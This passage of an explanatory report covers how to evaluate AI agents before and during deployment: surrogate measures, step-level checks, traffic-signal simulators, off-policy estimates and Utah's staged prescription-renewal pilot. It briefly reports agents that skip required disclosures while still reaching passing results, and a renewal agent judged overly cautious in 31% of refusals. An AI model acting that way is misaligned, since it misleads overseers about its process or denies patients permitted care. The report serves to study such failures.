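The new version looks clearly better, but it may have become good at spotting signs of anaemia in letters while giving less weight to other symptoms, such as a lump. If so, the error rate among patients without the warning sign might rise from 0.5% to 1.2%. The new version's true error rate would then be 0.03 × 30% + 0.97 × 1.2% ≈ 2.1%, slightly higher than the old one's. Random assignment makes the two groups comparable, but it can't correct for harm that the blood test doesn't detect.

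A surrogate index can work well in the right setting. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) used one to predict the effect of a business decision on revenue over 18 months. After the first month, its estimates were indistinguishable from those based on the actual revenue. A policy chosen instead to maximise revenue over the first one to six months showed no detectable improvement on the existing policy. Many companies use rougher methods. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026), a study of industry practice, found that people also use the term "surrogate index" for something as simple as a short-run effect multiplied by a fixed number.

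Hidden causes can bias even a carefully built index. For example, if patients with support at home are more likely both to turn up for an early blood test and to recover, past records will exaggerate how much the test helps. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) warns that this kind of error can lead to the surrogate paradox, in which a treatment improves the early measurement but worsens the late outcome.

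### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

In the 1980s doctors considered frequent extra heartbeats after a heart attack a plausible surrogate for sudden death, because people who have them are more likely to die. Some drugs suppress the extra beats, and the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested whether doing so saved lives. Researchers randomly assigned each patient to a drug or a placebo only after confirming that a drug could suppress that patient's extra beats, so the treatment had already worked as measured by the surrogate.

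The researchers stopped giving patients two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, because too many patients were dying. After an average of 10 months, 63 of the 755 patients taking one of these drugs had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 taking a placebo (3.5%), according to Journal Watch, a digest of medical research. Abnormal heart rhythms, which the drugs were supposed to prevent, killed 43 patients in the drug group and 16 in the placebo group.

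More early measurements might not have revealed the danger. Fainting, heart failure and other non-fatal problems were about equally common in the treatment and placebo groups, and the researchers could not explain the extra deaths. They found the harm by comparing the number of deaths in the two groups.

The result applies to a particular group of patients. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, a recent review, argues that doctors went too far in extending it to people with other heart conditions. The result also doesn't show that most surrogates fail, but it does show that a strong statistical link and a plausible biological explanation are not enough to justify dropping the final outcome. The hospital's blood test has little more evidence than that to support it.

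The hospital can keep a slow measure without following many patients. It would need about 2,300 patients for each agent to distinguish a 2% error rate from a 1% error rate by the usual statistical standards. At 400 referrals a day, it could enrol both groups in 12 days. Most of the delay would be the 90-day wait for diagnoses, and the early checks could continue during that time.

### Why good parts can make a bad whole

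Suppose a process has 20 steps, each of which succeeds 98% of the time regardless of what happened in the others. If one failure spoils the result, the whole process succeeds with probability

0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67.

In a 20-step process, about a third of cases go wrong even if every department accurately reports a 98% success rate for its step. For 95% of cases to succeed, each step would have to succeed about 99.7% of the time. If staff find and repair 90% of the failures at each step before the case moves on, each step's success rate rises to 99.8%, and about 96% of cases succeed overall.

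In practice, errors at different steps are seldom independent. If the same difficult 2% of cases failed at each of 20 steps, 98% of cases would finish without an error, but if a different 2% failed at each step, with no case failing twice, only 60% would. Each step would report a 2% error rate in both situations, so only someone who follows whole cases can tell them apart.

Mistakes are especially dangerous when an agent and its checker both make them. A second language model that reads the woman's letter will probably also call it routine, because the letter doesn't mention anaemia. The nurse does better because she has the blood result, even if she is no better at reading letters.

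Some errors arise from how steps fit together rather than from any single step. *Toward Workflow-Aware Benchmarking for Healthcare NLP Agents* (2026) notes that a system can do well on tests of its individual abilities and still fail a simulated case by handing over incomplete information or ignoring an update. In *MedOpenClaw and MedFlowBench* (2026), an agent had to compare a patient's brain scans from different dates to see how the disease had responded to treatment. Each image alignment was reasonable on its own, but the agent drifted into comparing scans from the same date, so the combined work no longer matched the clinical question.

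An organisation can also improve its own results by passing errors on. If the hospital's managers are judged on misplaced referrals, they could have the agent send every brief letter back to the family doctor as incomplete. The hospital's error rate would fall, but its figures would leave out the time patients spent waiting as a result. Long and colleagues' supply chain likewise did worse when they trained each company's agent only on that company's costs. One safeguard is to measure the time to the final outcome from when the patient first sees her doctor, not from when the hospital accepts the letter. Another is to let whoever receives the work decide whether it passes, as the family doctor does on day 3.

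### Step-by-step checks on working agents

*AgentEval* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) reports the most detailed test of step-level checking in business. The test covered agents that handled customer service, data analysis and document processing. Human experts rated 987 steps from 150 cases and judged that 195 had failed. A language model then tried to find the failures in three ways.

| What the model checked | Failed steps found | False alarm rate |
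|---|---|---|
| Final output only | 41% | 8% |
| Each step separately | 67% | 15% |
| Each step, with a map of which steps depend on which | 89% | 7% |

The comparison is a little unfair because the check on the final output can find only those early failures that visibly damage the end result. If a later step corrected the mistake, the customer may not have been harmed. The experts also judged the quality of each step, not whether the customer's problem stayed solved. The gain from the map is more convincing because the same model used the same scoring instructions with and without it.

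Across all 450 cases in the study, an earlier failure caused 63% of the failed steps. These errors were far from independent, unlike those in the 20-step calculation, so there is good reason to put the first checks near the start of a process. In a four-month pilot with 18 engineers, the median time to find the cause of a failure fell from 4.2 hours to 22 minutes. The system also raised 23 warnings that a new version was worse than the last, but only 8 were clearly genuine. The agents ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, which are old models by 2026 standards, so the mix of errors may now be different.

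A badly designed check can reject good work. *Pay for the Fault, Not the Flow* (2026) describes an agent whose step required it to name two images. It named two based on wrong evidence and passed. After a correction, it replied that no image contained what was needed, which failed the check but helped the final result. The paper concludes that nobody can tell from a step's output alone whether the step helps or harms. If a hospital fully accepted this, it would have to wait 90 days to judge anything, which is too long. But the hospital should let the agent answer "this letter doesn't give enough information" without counting that as a failure.

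An agent can also reach a correct result through a bad process. *CXBench* (2026), which tests customer-service agents in regulated industries, scores the result and the process separately. In a banking task, for example, an agent can file the right dispute for the right transaction but skip a disclosure it had to make to the customer first. *Work Agents* (2026), a survey of agents for office work, likewise warns that a correct answer does not establish that the operations behind it were correct. In the referral example, an agent might read somebody else's blood result and still put the patient in the right queue. It would pass the day-2 test but could then make a dangerous mistake with the next patient.

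People who review an agent's steps also make mistakes. In *From Review to Reuse* (2026), a diagram of the agent's workflow helped participants find errors that were not visible in the final output. One agent, for example, was supposed to pick out new reviews but had never compared them with the existing ones. Participants still reached the wrong verdict in 8 of 23 sessions. The diagram was less useful when they had to check the underlying data, so the researchers recommend linking each step to exactly what it used and produced. The triage nurse therefore needs the letter and the blood result on her screen, because a list of the agent's steps would not show that the patient is anaemic.

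## What can simulation and past records show before an agent acts?

The triage nurse can catch a wrong decision on day 2, but only after the agent has made it. Before the agent handles any patients, the hospital could try it on a computer model of its clinics, on last year's referrals, or on simulated patients played by a language model. These tests take hours instead of 90 days, and nobody gets hurt if the agent fails. How much the hospital can learn from a test depends on how closely the test resembles the real hospital.

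### Training a traffic-light controller

A digital twin is a virtual replica of a particular place, machine or process. *InterSim* (2026) describes how to build one for a road junction. Engineering documents supply the lanes, markings, signs and signal positions, and the local transport agency supplies traffic volumes and signal timings. Simulated cars then drive through the junction, and the software reports their delays, emissions and near misses. An agency that wants to move a lane or change a signal timing can test the change in the twin first.

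Engineers can also use a simulator to train a controller by trial and error, which is known as reinforcement learning. Every 10 seconds, for example, the controller reads the queues and chooses which lights turn green. The simulator moves the cars and returns a score, such as minus the number of cars waiting. In Q-learning, a common version of this method, the controller keeps an estimate *Q*(*s*, *a*) of the total score to expect after taking action *a* in situation *s*. After each step it updates the estimate:

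*Q*(*s*, *a*) ← *Q*(*s*, *a*) + *α*[*r* + *γ* max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′) − *Q*(*s*, *a*)].

Here *r* is the score the controller has just received, *s*′ is the new situation, and the maximum is over the actions *a*′ available there. *γ* sets the weight given to later scores, and *α* sets how far the estimate moves. Suppose the controller's estimate for turning the main road's light green was −40. Ten cars are now waiting, so *r* is −10, and the best action in the new situation has an estimate of −24. With *γ* = 0.9, the newly calculated value is −10 + 0.9 × (−24) = −31.6. With *α* = 0.5, the estimate moves halfway there, to −35.8. After many simulated hours, the controller picks the action with the highest estimate.

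Controllers often do well in simulation. *Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control* (2026) describes one that reduced average delay at a junction by 11% to 32%, depending on the direction of travel, compared with well-tuned conventional signals. *Autonomous Traffic Signal Optimization Using Digital Twin and Agentic AI* (2026) describes an agent that tries out plans in a digital twin before it changes the lights. Drivers waited 49 seconds on average, compared with 60 under fixed timings. But the 12 junctions were invented, so the twin was copying simulated traffic.

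### Where the simulator and the street differ

*Sim2Signal* (Al Rafi, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) sorts the differences between a simulator and real traffic into four kinds. All four have equivalents in the invented hospital.

| What differs | At a junction | At the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent observes | A detector in the road fails | A letter leaves out a blood test |
| What its actions do | The lights change only after a countdown | A patient cannot come on the day offered |
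| How the world behaves | Drivers slow down in snow | Referrals rise in winter |
| What counts as success | The city also cares about crashes and emissions | The hospital also cares about cancelled appointments |

The researchers used a second simulator as the "real" world and introduced one kind of difference at a time, so that they could measure each effect separately. They tested 18 remedies on 10 road networks modelled on places in the United States, Germany and China. Every kind of difference made the controllers perform worse. Delays of 20 to 60 seconds between a command and the change of lights did the most damage, but were among the easiest problems to fix. The remedies that worked for delays predicted what the traffic would look like when the lights changed, much as a good Beer Game player counts the beer already on its way.

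The other problems were harder to fix. When sensors were faulty or drivers behaved differently, a remedy that helped on one network could fail on another, and in some cases every remedy made things worse than using no remedy. Each result comes from a single run, and the tests left out pedestrians. Real streets can also differ from a simulator in all four ways at once.

Engineers who check a digital twin against measurements need to look at the direction of its errors as well as their size. In *A SUMO-Based Digital Twin for Evaluation of Conventional and Electric Vehicle Networks* (2025), simulated average speeds were 93.1% accurate but always too low. A consistent error like this may do little harm when a city compares two signal timing plans, because it affects both, but it matters more if the city wants to promise drivers a particular journey time. Sometimes engineers can't check the results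 against measurements. *Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control for IoT-Enabled Intersections* (2026) models a real junction in Kuwait from map data and traffic counts, but uses a simulator's default values for several other settings. Checking the simulated queues and delays would have required data from the junction's own equipment and permission from the traffic authority.

### Tests on real roads

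*Traffic light optimization with low penetration rate vehicle trajectory data* (Wang, Jerome and colleagues, 2024) reports both predicted and measured effects of retiming traffic signals in Birmingham, Michigan. The researchers modelled the queues mathematically, without reinforcement learning, using location data from a small share of passing cars. The model predicted that changing the relative timing of two neighbouring junctions on Adams Road by 36 seconds would cut midday delay there by about 16% and stops by about 27%. After the city retimed signals along the road in late March 2022, midday delay fell by 11% and stops by 21%.

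The model was roughly right, although the comparison is inexact. The prediction covered only two of the road's six junctions, while the measurement covered the whole road, and the final timings came from a separate calculation for all six. The table gives the measured change in average delay on both roads the city retimed.

| | Morning | Midday | Evening | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adams Road | −22% | −11% | −9% | −12% |
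| Old Woodward Avenue | −16% | +1% | −3% | −4% |

On Adams Road, the overall saving was 1.7 seconds per car at each junction. Wang and colleagues compared three weeks before the change with three weeks after it, without a control group of unchanged roads, so ordinary changes in traffic could explain part of the difference. Their model also holds traffic volume constant, so its prediction would be too optimistic if a faster road attracted more drivers.

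A field test in Richardson, Texas, shows what a simulation can miss even after careful preparation. Torabi, Zalila-Wenkstern and colleagues (2020), in *Deployment of a Plug-In Multi-Agent System for Traffic Signal Timing*, put software agents in charge of the signals at three junctions. The agents shared data on approaching cars and chose timings to reduce the expected delay. Average delay fell by 40%, from 27.9 to 16.7 seconds per car. That figure may overstate the agents' effect, because 45% of their hours were at weekends, compared with 27% for the city's existing system. But delay in weekday rush hours also fell, from 43.2 to 24.4 seconds, so the extra weekend hours do not explain the improvement.

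The city had spent two years examining the system before it went live. The team built a full replica of Richardson's traffic network, ran it on historical data, and then connected real signal controllers and live data to the simulation. Several problems still appeared only on the street:

- The simulated agents shared one clock, but the real controllers' clocks disagreed, so agents miscalculated when cars would arrive.
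- Some detectors failed by reporting the same thing for a long time, and others by changing at random.
- When an agent lost its connection, one direction kept getting the longest possible green light and the others got the shortest.
- Road works changed the layout of a junction.
- Heavy rain slowed communications and interfered with the detectors.

Torabi and colleagues fixed most of these problems with simple rules. For example, if an agent loses contact for more than two minutes, the city's ordinary controller takes over. The rules are easy to simulate once somebody knows they are needed. In *Deploying a Model Predictive Traffic Signal Control Algorithm*, Wang, Severino and colleagues (2022) assumed a constant level of congestion, based on past observations, where they had no good sensor data in Chattanooga, Tennessee.

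### Replaying old referrals

Past records have an advantage over a simulator because they describe real patients, including unusual ones, and enough time has passed for the outcomes to be known. The hospital could run its agent overnight on last year's 100,000 or so letters and count how many patients with tumours it would have put in the routine queue. The staff's past choices hardly affect that count, because the queue a patient joined did not determine whether she had a tumour. The test misses tumours that nobody diagnosed, and it cannot show how family doctors will write their letters once they know that an agent reads them.

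It is harder to find out whether patients would have done better if staff had treated them differently. Suppose the hospital wants an agent to send every patient with a certain kind of letter to a clinic that does all the tests in one day. Last year staff received 1,000 such letters and sent 20 of the patients to the clinic. Eighteen of the 20 did well.

The standard way to use such records is the inverse-propensity estimator. It gives extra weight to cases in which staff happened to do what the agent would do:

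*V* = (1/*n*) Σ [*π*(*aᵢ* | *xᵢ*) / *p*(*aᵢ* | *xᵢ*)] × *rᵢ*.

For each past case *i*, *xᵢ* is the information on record, *aᵢ* is what staff did and *rᵢ* is the result, here 1 if the patient did well and 0 if not. *p* is the probability that staff would choose that action for such a case, and *π* is the probability that the agent would. *V* estimates what the average result would have been if the agent had made the decisions.

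The agent would always choose the clinic, so *π* is 1 for the 20 patients who went there and 0 for the other 980, who add nothing to the estimate. Each of the 20 gets a weight of 1/0.02 = 50, and the estimate is 50 × 18/1,000 = 90%. If one more of the 20 had done badly, the estimate would have fallen by 5 percentage points. Allowing only for chance, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 70% to 97%.

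The formula can even give impossible answers, such as 110% if staff had happened to send 24 patients and 22 had done well. Statisticians often avoid this by dividing by the sum of the weights instead of the number of cases, which gives 22/24, or 92%. This estimate is steadier, but it is still based on 24 patients.

Long processes make the shortage of matching cases much worse, because the weights from each step multiply. If staff made the agent's choice half the time at each step, only about one case in 1,000 would match the agent for 10 steps in a row, and each such case would have a weight of 2¹⁰ = 1,024. Reweighting cannot show the effect of an action that staff never took.

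### Reasons that nobody wrote down

The estimator also assumes that, for patients who look the same on record, the choice of action had nothing to do with how well they were likely to do. Staff often have reasons that never reach the record. Suppose 70% of the 1,000 patients were fit and 30% were frail, and that the clinic works well for 90% of fit patients and 40% of frail ones. Sending everybody would succeed for

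0.7 × 90% + 0.3 × 40% = 75%.

But the nurses telephoned patients first and sent only those who sounded fit. Nobody recorded that, so the estimator gives 90%. More records would make the estimate more precise but no more accurate. With 100,000 letters and 2,000 clinic patients, the hospital would be wrongly confident that the figure was between 89% and 91%.

One remedy is to ask the nurses how they chose and to start recording this. A stronger one is to make some choices at random and record the probability of each, as the researchers did with some of the pipe inspections in Flint. The hospital could do this among patients for whom staff think either option is reasonable.

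### How much of a process do past records cover?

In *The Stochastic Gap*, Pal and Bhattacharya (2026) propose checking how often past records cover the decisions an agent will face. They used a public log of purchasing at a multinational company, with 251,734 cases, about 1.6 million events and 42 kinds of action, such as recording a delivery or removing a block on a payment. They treated the process as a Markov model, in which the next step depends only on the current state of the case.

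If *N*(*s*) is the number of times state *s* occurs and *N*(*s*, *a*) is the number of times staff or software then took action *a*, the estimated probability of that action is *N*(*s*, *a*)/*N*(*s*). The paper's "blind mass" is the share of decisions whose combination of state and action occurs fewer than *τ* times in the log.

When the state was just the latest activity, there were 42 states, and 3.2% of decisions had fewer than 1,000 examples. Pal and Bhattacharya then added the type of item, its value, whether the invoice had to be checked against a delivery, and whether a person or a computer had acted. That produced 668 states, and the share rose to 12.5%. (The paper's abstract gives a rise from 1.65% to 12.5%, but the smaller figure uses a threshold of 50 examples, not 1,000.)

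Some of this increase occurs simply because dividing the same records into more groups leaves fewer in each. The right threshold depends on which errors matter. If an action goes wrong 2% of the time, there is a 36% chance that 50 examples contain no errors, so 50 would be far too few for the hospital's referrals.

The two researchers also tested a rule for handing decisions to a person. The agent had to do so if the state had fewer than 50 examples, if a lot of money was at stake, or if past next steps varied too much. They measured that variation by entropy:

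*H* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*,

where *p* is the probability of each next step. Four equally common next steps give an entropy of 2 bits. With a limit of 2 bits, the agent could handle 72% of individual steps, but only 50% of cases could run from start to finish without a person. With a limit of 1.5 bits, the figures were 53% and 7%. An organisation that counted only the steps would greatly overestimate how many whole cases it could automate.

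Pal and Bhattacharya wanted to see whether they could predict an agent's performance from the log. They built a simple agent from the earliest 80% of cases and tested it on the remaining 50,347. The agent took the most common next step unless the rule required it to ask a person.

| Entropy limit | Agent's steps that matched the log | Cases with no mismatch, with human help | Cases with no mismatch and no human help | Requests for help per case |
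|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 bits | 68% | 56% | 3% | 3.0 |
| 2 bits | 64% | 50% | 16% | 2.3 |
| 2.25 bits | 62% | 45% | 23% | 1.9 |

The agent's steps matched the log about as often as the earlier records implied, with an average gap of 3.4 percentage points. A company could therefore estimate, before buying an agent, how often it would need people. The test is a much weaker measure of safety. Pal and Bhattacharya describe cases with no mismatch as completed safely, but a mismatch means only that the agent chose a different step from the one in the log. A mismatch such as recording an invoice before a delivery might be harmless, while copying an employee's mistake would count as a success. A language model that reads the documents might also do better than this agent, or do things that have no precedent in the log.

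### Simulated customers and patients

Many agents also have to talk to people, and developers increasingly test them with a second language model playing the customer. In τ-bench, a widely used test, the agent must help a simulated customer with a problem while following company policy. The software scores the result automatically.

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compares 31 of these simulated customers with 451 people on the same 165 tasks, using the same agent. The simulated customers varied less than the people and were more cooperative. They gave more information at the start and objected less when a conversation went wrong, which could change how often the agent succeeded. The models that rated the conversations also often gave higher marks than people did.

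A cooperative simulated customer can make a task easier without the score showing it. *UserProxyBench* (2026) gives an example in which the simulated customer volunteers a phone number before the agent asks for it. The agent can still get full marks, although the task was partly meant to test whether it would ask. Similarly, a simulated patient might mention both tiredness and weight loss in her first message, while a real patient might mention only the tiredness. An agent that never asks about weight would pass the test but miss the real patient's weight loss.

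*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated customers with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria on online shopping tasks. The simulations made agents look too good on moderately difficult tasks and too bad on hard ones, so developers can't correct the results just by subtracting a margin. Changing the model that played the customer moved the agents' success rate by up to 9 percentage points. The simulations were also a worse guide for speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English than for others, so a public service that relied on them could miss problems that affect particular groups.

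Researchers have tested simulated patients less directly. In *Do LLMs Triage Like Clinicians?* (2025), language models question a simulated patient and decide which hospital department she should go to. The researchers asked three physicians to play patients, then chose GPT-4o to simulate patients because its conversations were closest to the physicians'. When they replaced GPT-4o with DeepSeek-Chat, the results for the models doing the triage stayed broadly the same. That is encouraging, but physicians know which symptoms matter, and both simulators may be more forthcoming than a frightened patient.

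*Automatic Interactive Evaluation for Large Language Models with State Aware Patient Simulator* (2024) describes an earlier patient simulator that behaved much like people acting as patients, but more consistently. The researchers considered this consistency a strength, and it does make tests easier to repeat. But real patients forget things, change their minds and misunderstand questions, and an agent has to cope with this.

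### What to use simulation for

Simulation is good at ruling out bad designs, particularly when the flaw doesn't depend on uncertain facts. Suppose the invented hospital has 80 urgent appointments a day and a new version of the agent marks 100 patients a day as urgent. A model of the booking system would show the backlog growing by 20 patients a day. After 56 days it would reach 1,120 patients and the wait for an urgent appointment would be two weeks, so the hospital can reject that version without knowing which patients have tumours.

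Staff can also use simulation to rehearse rare events that could take years to happen naturally. They could make the simulated booking system fail halfway through a reservation, or double the number of referrals overnight, and see whether the agent asks for help. Seshadri and colleagues found that simulations can underestimate how well agents do on hard tasks, so developers should read the conversations with simulated people before they discard a design over a poor result.

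A good simulation result cannot show that an agent is safe if the agent's behaviour depends on facts missing from the simulation. The Richardson agents passed tests with a replica of the whole city network, but the replica did not include clocks that disagreed.

### Will better simulators close the gap?

A deployment in Tennessee gives good reason for optimism about training in simulation. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained controllers for variable speed limits in a traffic simulator, then deployed them directly on 17 miles of the I-24 freeway. By the end of April 2024, the controllers had made about 10 million decisions affecting 8 million trips. The simulator did not have to be perfect, because safety rules blocked speed limits that the road authorities would not allow. The decision and trip counts don't measure whether traffic improved, but the deployment shows that a controller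 trained in a simulator can keep running on a busy road.

Simulated people are improving too. *UserProxyBench* cites work in which models built to imitate users were more humanlike than ordinary assistants told to play users. A simulator may also be useful before it is realistic, because developers often only need to know which of two agents is better. *MirrorBench* (2026) describes an earlier project, SimulatorArena, in which simulated users ranked AI assistants in nearly the same order as people did, although only for maths tutoring and writing documents. Engineers can also turn every failure in the field into a new test, as they could by including the clocks in Richardson in every later simulation.

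This kind of progress depends on comparing the simulator with reality and correcting it. Researchers in Birmingham could do that after three weeks, using data from the same source as their model. The hospital would wait 90 days for each comparison, so it could make about four a year, and its clinics might change in the meantime. Adding detail also requires more data, as it did with the purchasing log when the number of states rose from 42 to 668.

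Some details would be missing from the hospital's records however long it waited. A simulator built only from those records would include tired patients with brief letters, but not their blood results, which the laboratory holds. It could generate thousands of patients like the woman with the tumour without marking any of them as anaemic, and the agent would get good scores for putting them in the routine queue.

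## How can an agent's authority be widened in stages?

A simulator built from the hospital's records would leave out the blood results, so the hospital eventually has to try its agent on real referrals. Staged deployment limits the harm this could do. The hospital gives the agent a little authority, collects evidence, and gives it more only if the evidence is good.

### Five stages

| Stage | What the agent does | What the hospital can learn | What it cannot learn |
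|---|---|---|---|
| Silent trial | Sorts live referrals, but nobody uses its choices | How its choices compare with those of staff and, later, which were right | How staff and patients would respond to its choices |
| Advice | Suggests a queue, and a clerk decides | When staff follow it and when they overrule it | How it would do without them |
| Action after approval | Prepares each booking, which goes ahead once a nurse approves | Which errors nurses catch | Which errors nurses miss, until outcomes arrive |
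| Action with later review | Books at once, and a nurse checks every decision afterwards | What happens when the agent acts first | Which errors nurses miss, until outcomes arrive |
| Action with sampled review | Books at once, and a nurse checks perhaps 5% of decisions | Roughly how often it makes errors that a nurse can see | Which of the unchecked patients are in the wrong queue |

In a silent trial, staff sort each referral without seeing the agent's choice, so the choice can't influence the outcome. This is also true of a replay of last year's letters, but a silent trial uses current letters and live data connections.

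If staff choose the urgent queue and the agent would have chosen the routine one, the hospital learns who was right within two weeks, when a specialist sees the patient. If both choose the routine queue, as they probably would have for the woman with the tumour, the hospital waits 90 days to learn whether they were right.

A silent trial can put staff in a difficult position. Suppose the agent marks a patient as urgent after a clerk has marked her as routine. If nobody looks at the agent's choice, the patient may wait three months with a serious illness. But if a nurse sees it and moves her up the queue, the trial is no longer silent for her. One compromise is to record both choices and then have a nurse review the disagreements, which protects some patients and still shows what the agent would have done.

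Approvals are hard to interpret because a nurse who reads every letter and one who clicks "approve" 320 times a day without reading leave the same record. The hospital could tell them apart by adding invented referrals with known errors. If the nurses caught only 12 of 20, the hospital would know that a high approval rate was partly due to inattention.

Later review protects a patient only if the nurse can correct the error before the reversal window closes, as she can with the day-2 check. Sampled review leaves 95% of patients unchecked, so it doesn't protect most of them.

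### Renewing prescriptions in Utah

Utah is using the later stages to test an agent from Doctronic, a company that runs an AI health assistant and a telehealth service. The agent renews existing prescriptions for chronic conditions. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that the law does not technically allow this, but that Utah waived its requirements and the federal Food and Drug Administration signalled that it did not plan to intervene. The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which is the final text despite its title. The parties signed it in October 2025, and the system was live by January.

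A patient proves her identity and photographs her pill bottle or its label. The agent reads the label and looks her up in Surescripts, a network that shares prescription records. It then asks why she takes the drug, whether it is working, and whether she has had side effects, new illnesses or the blood tests the drug requires. It also checks her allergies and other medicines. If everything is in order, it renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days.

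The agent may renew only the drugs on an approved list of about 190 entries. It may not renew controlled substances, start a new drug or change a treatment. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* says that the pilot also excludes ADHD drugs and injections. The article says the pilot excludes pain drugs too, but the list includes ibuprofen, naproxen and several other pain drugs.

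The original list also includes flecainide, one of the two drugs that increased deaths in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial. Flecainide can suit a patient with an irregular heartbeat and an otherwise healthy heart, but a heart attack since her last prescription could make it dangerous. The agent asks about new medical events, so her safety depends largely on whether she mentions the heart attack. Utah has since removed one drug from the list, according to *Healthcare AI*, the state's slides for the medical board, which do not name the drug.

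The agent must pass a case to a doctor if it falls outside the guidelines, looks complicated or raises a safety concern. It must do the same if the information conflicts, for example when Surescripts shows a newer prescription with a different dose. Patients can ask for a doctor at any point. Pharmacists can see that an AI system produced the renewal and can send it to a Doctronic doctor.

Review by doctors becomes lighter in three phases.

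| Phase | Cases | What doctors review |
|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 patients | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| Two | Next 1,000 patients | Every decision, afterwards |
| Three | All later patients | 5% to 10% of renewals each month, all escalated cases each quarter, and performance and clinical outcomes once a year |

The agreement sets the first threshold at 250 patients in total. Becker's Hospital Review, relaying a Politico report, instead describes it as 250 prescriptions in each class of drug, which would come to 2,250 or more because the list has at least nine classes. With 250 patients, a drug that accounts for 1% of requests would come up only two or three times before phase two.

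Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* says that the company will check 10% of phase-two cases, but the agreement requires doctors to review every one.

Doctronic must send the state a monthly report giving the number of requests the agent accepted and refused, how often doctors agreed with each kind of decision, any complaints, and a random sample of cases with patients' names removed. The company must also report any harm to a patient's health from a renewal "of which Participant becomes aware", so the state relies on Doctronic learning of the harm first. A final report is due within 30 days of the end of the agreement.

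The agreement lists what Doctronic must measure in each phase, such as the rate of agreement with doctors, but sets no pass mark for any of them. It also doesn't include a silent trial. The evidence Doctronic offered beforehand was a study of 500 urgent-care consultations, in which its system's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2% of cases. Doctronic's leaders helped write that study, and it covered urgent care rather than prescription renewals.

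### Did doctors agree in 91% or 97% of cases?

In May 2026, the state published results for the pilot's first five months, which TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* and Fierce Healthcare both report. The agent recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first doctor to review those recommendations agreed with 91% of them. In the other 9%, the first doctor wanted more information and a second doctor looked at the case. At least one of the two doctors found the renewal appropriate in 97% of the cases where the agent recommended it.

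Both figures are correct, but 91% is the better measure of agreement. Doctronic sought a second opinion only when the first doctor had not accepted the agent's recommendation, so the second opinion could only raise the agreement figure. If a second doctor had also reviewed the renewals that the first one accepted, and had questioned 9% of them, both doctors would have accepted only about 83% of the agent's recommendations (0.91 × 0.91).

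The agent declined to renew in the remaining 28% of cases. Doctors thought it was right to do so in 69% of these and overly cautious in 31%. Across all requests, agent and doctor agreed in

0.72 × 91% + 0.28 × 69% ≈ 85%.

If "overly cautious" means that the doctor would have renewed the prescription, doctors favoured renewal in 0.72 × 91% + 0.28 × 31% ≈ 74% of all requests. An agent that approved everything would therefore have agreed with them 74% of the time. Doctronic's agent agreed with them more often, but high agreement is fairly easy to achieve when most requests are routine.

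The reviewing doctors worked with Doctronic and judged each case on the information the agent had collected. If the agent failed to ask about a symptom, the doctor would have had little reason to suspect it. Agreement with doctors is also a proxy for patient outcomes, and the published results do not compare the two. The American College of Physicians argues in a letter about the pilot that agreement rates alone do not establish that the agent is safe to work independently.

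Some of the other evidence is reassuring. About three months into the pilot, neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Doctronic rated the cases where doctors disagreed with the agent as "minor-to-moderate risk" at worst. An outside team that tried to trick the system found potential weaknesses, but the state judged that ordinary users were unlikely to come to harm.

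### The medical board's objection

On 20 April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately, in a letter signed by 11 of its 14 members. They complained that the board had heard about the agreement only once the system was live. They also argued that a renewal is a medical decision and a chance to adjust a dose, notice a side effect or find that a drug no longer works. Without that chance, they wrote, patients could stay on the wrong treatment for months or years.

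The state refused the next day, in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026). It argued mainly that the pilot already met the normal standard of care because a doctor still reviewed every renewal. It added that patients must see a doctor, in person or by video, at regular intervals, and that the state could change or cancel the pilot if it did not meet safety benchmarks.

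The argument about doctors' review works for phase one but not for phase two, when a patient may have taken the drug for some time before a doctor reads her case. The regular visits are a better answer to the board's concern about later phases, if they are frequent enough.

The board could also have asked what information the agent lacks. In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy considered in its *Policy Memorandum* (2026) whether to require access to the health record held by the patient's usual doctor. Without that access, the agent depends on the patient to say whether a recent blood test was normal, a problem similar to the invented hospital's with the laboratory. The state's slides list "improved" requirements for health records among the changes to the pilot.

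In March, *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (Stanford Law School, 2026) criticised the pilot for having no plans for an independent evaluation. The state has since begun one and set up a working group with the medical board. In August, seven months after launch, the pilot was still in phase one. *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (Origo, 2026), a Hungarian article from October, says that a doctor still had to approve every renewal.

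The agreement lasts 12 months and allows one extension of up to 12 more months. Judging by the signature dates, the first term ended in late October 2026, so expecting three phases in one year was far too optimistic.

Utah has nevertheless approved more pilots. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) describes three that the state announced on 5 October. August AI's pilot also renews prescriptions, and its renewals will likewise move from review beforehand to review afterwards. Nolla Health's prescribes acne treatments to patients who do not already have a prescription, and the third plans pelvic-floor exercises. *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (Stevens, 2026) reports that the state announced outside evaluators at the same time.

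### What a clean record proves

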